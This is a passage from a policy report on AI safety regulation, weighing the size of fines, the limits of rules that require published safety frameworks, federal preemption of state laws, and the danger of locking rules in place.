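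Other critics find the rules far too weak for the harm feared. California can impose a fine of at most $1 million for one violation, which is 0.002 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. The European maximum of 3 per cent would be $1.5 billion for the same company, and the White House accord has no fines. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on making companies implement and publish safety frameworks, but a published framework doesn't stop an AI agent. If the risk of extinction is anywhere near the 10 per cent that some researchers fear, rules that mostly require documents reduce it very little. The rules are justified by their low cost and the information they produce, and anyone who accepts the higher risk estimates also has a strong case for containment rules and emergency powers.

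A weak federal law could also displace stronger ones. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the company's draft serves its business interests and could forestall stricter regulation. Bullock thought the earlier federal draft was the best framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good as written, because it overrode so many state laws. According to the think tank FAI, the first version of the FRONTIER Act would still have overridden new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

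Companies would find a single national rule simpler. But in a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that favours independent verifiers, warns against trying to write perfect rules and "freezing them in place". Europe's 2001 directive still governs most GM crops 25 years later, and legislators have no reason to assume that an AI law will be easier to replace once companies have organised themselves around it.
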